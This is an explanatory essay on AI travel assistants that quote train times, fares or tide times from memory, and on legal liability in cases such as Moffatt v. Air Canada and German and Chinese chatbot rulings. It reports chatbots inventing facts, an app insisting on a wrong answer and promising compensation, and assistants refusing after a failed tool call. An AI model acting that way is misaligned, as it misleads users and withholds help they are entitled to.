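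An assistant may also refuse unnecessarily after a failed first attempt. In another example, a weather tool returns an error for "Lisbon" that points to its list of places. The small model should try the Portuguese name, "Lisboa", but it sends "Lisbon" again. An assistant that gave up at that point would tell the traveller that no forecast was available, although the tool had one under "Lisboa".

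Training against unnecessary refusals can cause the first fault to return. After Pötzsch and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on their examples, it recognised 87.5 percent of the cases in which one of its tools was relevant, up from 81.25 percent. But it recognised only 66 to 69 percent of the cases in which no tool fitted the question, down from 76 percent. The training examples included no cases in which no tool fitted, which probably explains the drop.

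### The case against refusing

The best argument against a strict refusal is that the traveller still has to make a decision. A hiker who gets no closing time may ask another hiker, open an old blog, try a different chatbot that answers "17:30" without a caveat, or just guess. If the model's memory is right 70 percent of the time and the hiker's guess only 40 percent, withholding the figure seems to protect the assistant's record for accuracy while leaving the hiker worse off.

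An unverified figure makes checking seem unnecessary, as it probably did for the couple on Mount Misen. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, most respondents verified AI answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching for other information or inspecting sources, which supports the idea that people will look elsewhere if they see a reason to.

In the ropeway example, a refusal can cost hikers less than a labelled estimate if it leads more of them to check the time. Suppose that checking costs €10 and that 80 percent of hikers check after a refusal that points them to the notice at the station. The rest guess, and 60 percent of those who guess miss the ropeway. The refusal then costs €32 per hiker on average. Suppose instead that the assistant gives a labelled estimate of 17:30, and only 30 percent check. The rest follow the estimate, and 30 percent of those who follow it miss the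 ropeway. The average cost is then €45, even though the model's memory is much more reliable than the hikers' guesses.

If nobody can check the figure, the refusal costs €120 and the estimate costs €60, so the objection is right about travellers who have no other source. Even for them, the cautious limit is better than the estimate if the assistant knows a bound, because it costs €18.

The assistant often can't tell which situation the traveller is in, but it can cover more than one in the same reply. It can write, "I couldn't load today's timetable, so I don't know when the last ropeway leaves. The notice at the upper station has the time, or you can phone the operator. If you can't do either, I'd get there by 16:00, because the earliest closing time I know of is 16:30." A company with a strict lookup rule would have to allow the last sentence as an exception, or give its assistant a stored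 copy of the winter timetable so that 16:30 comes from a source.

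## Who is legally responsible for a wrong figure

A traveller who misses the 21:52 from Brackenford because an assistant gave the time as 22:47 may want somebody to pay for the hotel. The chance of getting the money back depends largely on whose assistant it was. A railway whose assistant is wrong has misinformed its own customer. A ticket seller or comparison site doesn't run the train but usually earns money from the booking. The developer of a general assistant such as ChatGPT often has no part in the journey.

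In cases that were not about train times, a Canadian tribunal and a German court held companies responsible for what their own chatbots told customers, while a Chinese court rejected a claim against the developer of a general assistant.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On November 11, 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. He asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the chatbot as saying that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

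Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the refund on November 17, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The airline still didn't pay the refund, so Moffatt went to the tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to know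 which part of the site was accurate, or to check one part against another.

The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline owed the duty because it was selling a service to a consumer, and Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he didn't explain what care would have been enough. The decision therefore doesn't establish whether a lookup rule would have protected the airline.

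Moffatt had learned by phone that the reduced fare was about C$380 each way, and Rivers used that figure because Air Canada offered no other. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages should have been C$670.88, because the decision contains two arithmetic errors of C$10 each, both to Moffatt's disadvantage. The tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, which total C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto with charges and tax comes to C$464.23, not C$474.23.

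The case is a weak precedent. The tribunal hears small claims under C$5,000, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Steve Hedley, a legal academic, called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, in an email exchange titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024). Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never supplied the relevant part, so Rivers did not decide whether such terms could protect an airline. Another airline that supplied its tariff could get a different result.

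Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it should apply equally to a departure time that a language model generated from memory and to one that an employee typed into a script.

### A German clinic's chatbot

A higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot on its website that answered questions and took bookings. In April 2025 somebody asked it whether the company's two managing directors, both doctors, were medical specialists. It answered yes to three versions of the question and gave three different specialist titles. The doctors held none of them, and two of the titles don't exist. The consumer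 association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct because the chatbot worked autonomously. The court disagreed because the company had put the chatbot into service and could control what it told customers. After the association's first letter, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter.

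The company also said that the chatbot drew only on the company's web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the two doctors. If so, the chatbot had a correct source and still gave wrong answers, as travel assistants sometimes do after a lookup. The judges didn't need to decide whether this was true. They held that a careful business would have expected customers to ask about specialist titles and realised that the chatbot might make up the answer. A railway can foresee questions about its last train at least as easily, so connecting its assistant to the timetable may not be enough of a defence if nobody tests the answers. The court noted, however, that health businesses must meet especially strict standards.

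The judges did not decide whether a company is responsible when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. A traveller who asks "When is the last train?" therefore has a stronger claim than one who asks "The last train is at 22:47, isn't it?"

The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper sees this ruling and Moffatt as early signs that courts are in effect making companies strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for what their website chatbots tell customers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar decision in the United States. Under AB 316, a 2025 California law, a defendant can't argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but can still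 dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

### Ticket sellers and comparison sites

A company that sells other companies' tickets has less control over the timetable than the railway, but that is unlikely to excuse it for giving a time its assistant never checked. The German law in the Aesthetify case covers misleading conduct that promotes a company's own business or another company's.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. Under this guidance, a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. The agent must answer questions about prices accurately. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

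In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service's agent recommends the cheapest deal that fits a customer's wishes. The results should be accurate, and the service should clearly disclose what data it searched, how much of the market it covered and any limitations. If the agent recommended a €47 flight from memory, it would have searched no data, so the service could not honestly make this disclosure. The guidance therefore comes close to requiring a lookup, although it never mentions one.

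The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, but the consumer law it explains is. The CMA also wants a person to check regularly that an agent's answers are right. Nobody can review every departure time before the traveller sees it, so staff would have to check samples and have software check the rest.

### Rules on fares and timetables

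Older rules already govern how companies present fares and timetables, whether a person, a web page or an assistant gives them.

Article 23 of the EU's Regulation 1008/2008 covers fares offered or published in any form for flights from EU airports. The price must be the final one, including all unavoidable and foreseeable taxes, charges and fees. If a flight from Lisbon to Rome costs €47 plus €14 in airport charges, an airline's assistant that quotes "€47" breaks the rule even if it has just looked the fare up. If it quotes the full €61 from memory and the price has since risen to €75, it probably breaks the rule too, because €61 is no longer the price the customer has to pay. The Court of Justice applied another part of Article 23, on optional extras, to an online travel agent in 2012, so a company that sells tickets for another company's flights is not exempt.

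The US rule, 14 CFR 399.84, treats an air fare advertised by an airline or ticket agent as deceptive unless it is the entire price the customer must pay. Elliott (2026) writes in *The rest of the world is protecting air travelers* that the Transportation Department is dismantling its passenger protections, so the rule may not last in this form.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/1926 requires transport operators and authorities to supply their timetables through a national access point, a public portal where other companies can find the data. A later amendment extends this duty in stages to real-time data, such as delays and cancellations. The regulation doesn't require an assistant to use the data, but a service that does must name the source and, for timetables, state when the data was last updated. An assistant that recalls 22:47 from memory instead of taking 21:52 from the portal presumably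 has no such duty, because it has used none of the data.

Rail travellers have a more direct right to information. Regulation 2021/782 requires railways, and ticket vendors and tour operators that sell rail tickets, to tell passengers on request about timetables, the conditions for the lowest fares and disruptions. Railways must also share real-time information with the vendors that sell their tickets, so a vendor whose assistant gives an outdated time can't easily argue that it had no access to the current one.

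| Rule | Who has to comply | Does it cover a general assistant's recalled figure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU air fares, Regulation 1008/2008 | Anyone offering or publishing fares for flights from the EU | Unclear, because the assistant states a fare but offers no ticket |
| US air fares, 14 CFR 399.84 | Airlines and ticket agents | Probably not, unless the assistant arranges the booking |
| EU travel data, Delegated Regulation 2017/1926 | Operators, authorities and services that reuse their data | Probably not |
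| EU rail passengers, Regulation 2021/782 | Railways, and vendors and tour operators selling rail tickets | No |

The clearest duties fall on companies that already have the timetable or the price list. General assistants have few of these duties, even when they answer the same questions.

### General assistants

In early 2025 a Mr. Liang asked a Chinese AI app about university admissions, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he tried to correct it, the app replied that the information was correct, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026).

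The court decided that the promise did not bind the developer, because the app was not its agent and a user could not reasonably rely on such a statement. It treated the app as a service, not a product, so Liang had to show the developer was at fault. In its view, Chinese law requires developers to take steps to improve accuracy but not to guarantee a correct answer, and no developer could check every answer on every subject. The developer had used common safeguards and displayed warnings. Liang had also suffered no actual loss.

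This is almost the opposite of Moffatt on whether a customer may rely on a chatbot. The difference makes some sense, because an airline knows its own refund policy, while the developer of a general app doesn't run the university. But the court also expected such services to be about as reliable as others on the market, with higher standards where lives are at stake. Once most general assistants look up train times, a developer whose assistant still answers from memory could fall below that level. The court did not address this, and Chinese courts have so far been "pragmatic on accuracy", according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

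German courts have been stricter with general AI services, though in cases that don't help travellers much. In May 2026 a Munich court ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had tied two publishers to subscription scams by confusing them with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and prohibited most of the false claims (LG München I, 2026). The judges reasoned that Google could at least compare a summary with the pages it was based on, which is much the same check that travel companies can run on a draft answer. Google intends to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital (2026).

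The publishers won because the summaries had damaged their reputation. A railway could perhaps use the same argument if a summary falsely described it as bankrupt, but a traveller who misses a train has a different kind of loss. A Hamburg ruling is also of limited use to that traveller. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false claim about an association's funding, but only because the claim was publicly accessible. An answer about tonight's train usually appears in a private conversation.

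Consumer law on misleading statements doesn't fit general assistants well either. In Germany, the law covers only statements directly connected with selling or supplying something. Aesthetify's chatbot ended each false answer by offering an appointment, whereas a general assistant that gives a train time usually isn't selling a ticket. If the developer takes a commission or the assistant makes the booking, the developer starts to look like a ticket seller. A paying subscriber has a contract with the developer and could argue that the service was careless, but that argument would be hard to win over a single wrong train time.

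Some airlines don't let general assistants book flights. United Airlines has barred third-party AI assistants from booking or managing flights since November 11, 2026, according to *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights* (Corry, 2026). The assistants may still search and compare flights, but a human must complete the checkout. That person can see United's real fare before paying, which limits the harm if the assistant quoted a wrong one.

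### Notices that tell users to check

Many assistants display a notice such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." The Hangzhou court counted similar notices in the developer's favour. They appeared on the app's welcome page, in its user agreement and prominently in the interface.

Aesthetify argued before the Hamm court that people know AI makes errors and check its answers. The judges knew of no evidence for this and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they believe machines make fewer errors than people. They added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. Most users told Warren and colleagues that they check answers, which gives the company's argument some support, but they may not check on an evening when the last train leaves early.

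Google made a similar argument in Munich, pointing to the links beside each summary. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It also noted that the summary itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so a clearer notice might matter in another case.

A general notice is a poor substitute for checking, whatever its legal effect. It appears beside both the 21:52 that the assistant looked up and the 22:47 that it recalled, so a traveller can't use it to decide which time to doubt. A specific warning, such as "I couldn't load today's timetable", probably protects the company better, because a customer who has read it can hardly claim to have relied on a current time.

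### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853, which applies from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the traveller in Brackenford can't use it to recover the price of a hotel room, even if the assistant was plainly defective.

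The walkers at Sully Island would have had a better argument if the tide had injured them and the new rules had applied. The developer could still reply that the tide time was information, which the directive's introductory text excludes from the definition of a product. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

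A wrong tide time closely resembles a wrong number of hours in a newspaper column. But the newspaper only carried the columnist's advice, while an assistant is software that produces the false time itself. An injured walker could argue that the program is defective because it answers safety questions without consulting a tide table. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat an assistant's wrong answer like the newspaper's advice or like a software defect. If the directive applies, the developer can't exclude its liability in its terms of use, although a warning may affect how much safety users can expect.

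### Whether liability leads to lookups

If companies have to pay for their assistants' mistakes, they have a financial reason to look figures up, and legislators might not need to require it. Suppose a company's assistant answers 100,000 questions a year about last departures. As in the ropeway example, each error costs the traveller €200, and the assistant is wrong 30 percent of the time from memory and 3 percent of the time with a lookup. Lookups then prevent 27,000 errors a year, which would have cost travellers €5.4 million. If connecting and maintaining the service costs €50,000 a year and each lookup costs 1 cent, the company spends €51,000. It breaks even if just under one in 100 of those travellers would have claimed successfully.

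For a hotel that answers 10,000 such questions, the same connection would be justified only if more than nine in 100 errors led to a successful claim. If each error cost the traveller only €4, even the company with 100,000 questions would save €1,080 a year at a claim rate of one in 100. A railway has the strongest incentive to connect its assistant because it already has its timetable in digital form and may pay much less than €50,000.

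The share of successful claims may be even lower than one in 100. Moffatt waited almost 15 months from the first refund request to the decision, for damages of C$650.88. Someone who had to pay €30 for a taxi probably won't make a claim. Moffatt had also kept a screenshot, which many travellers won't do before they know that the answer is wrong. The company usually has a record of the conversation and of any lookup, but it may not volunteer a record that proves the traveller right.

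Consumer associations can act before anyone loses money. In the Aesthetify case, the association needed only three false answers, and the company now risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it culpably breaks the order. An association could ask a railway's assistant for a hundred departure times and compare them with the timetable. An order against the railway might be harder to word, though, because the right answer about a last train can change every few months, whereas the Aesthetify order names the false titles.

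Liability can also lead a company to remove an answer without replacing it with a better one. Aesthetify instructed its chatbot to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and added a filter that suppressed the German word for "specialist". The filter stopped the false claims but presumably also blocked true ones, since the company's website had advertised other doctors who were specialists. A railway could avoid giving wrong times just as easily by having its assistant refuse every question about departures. Travellers would then have to find the time themselves, and some would ask a general assistant, whose developer is much less likely to have to pay for a wrong answer.
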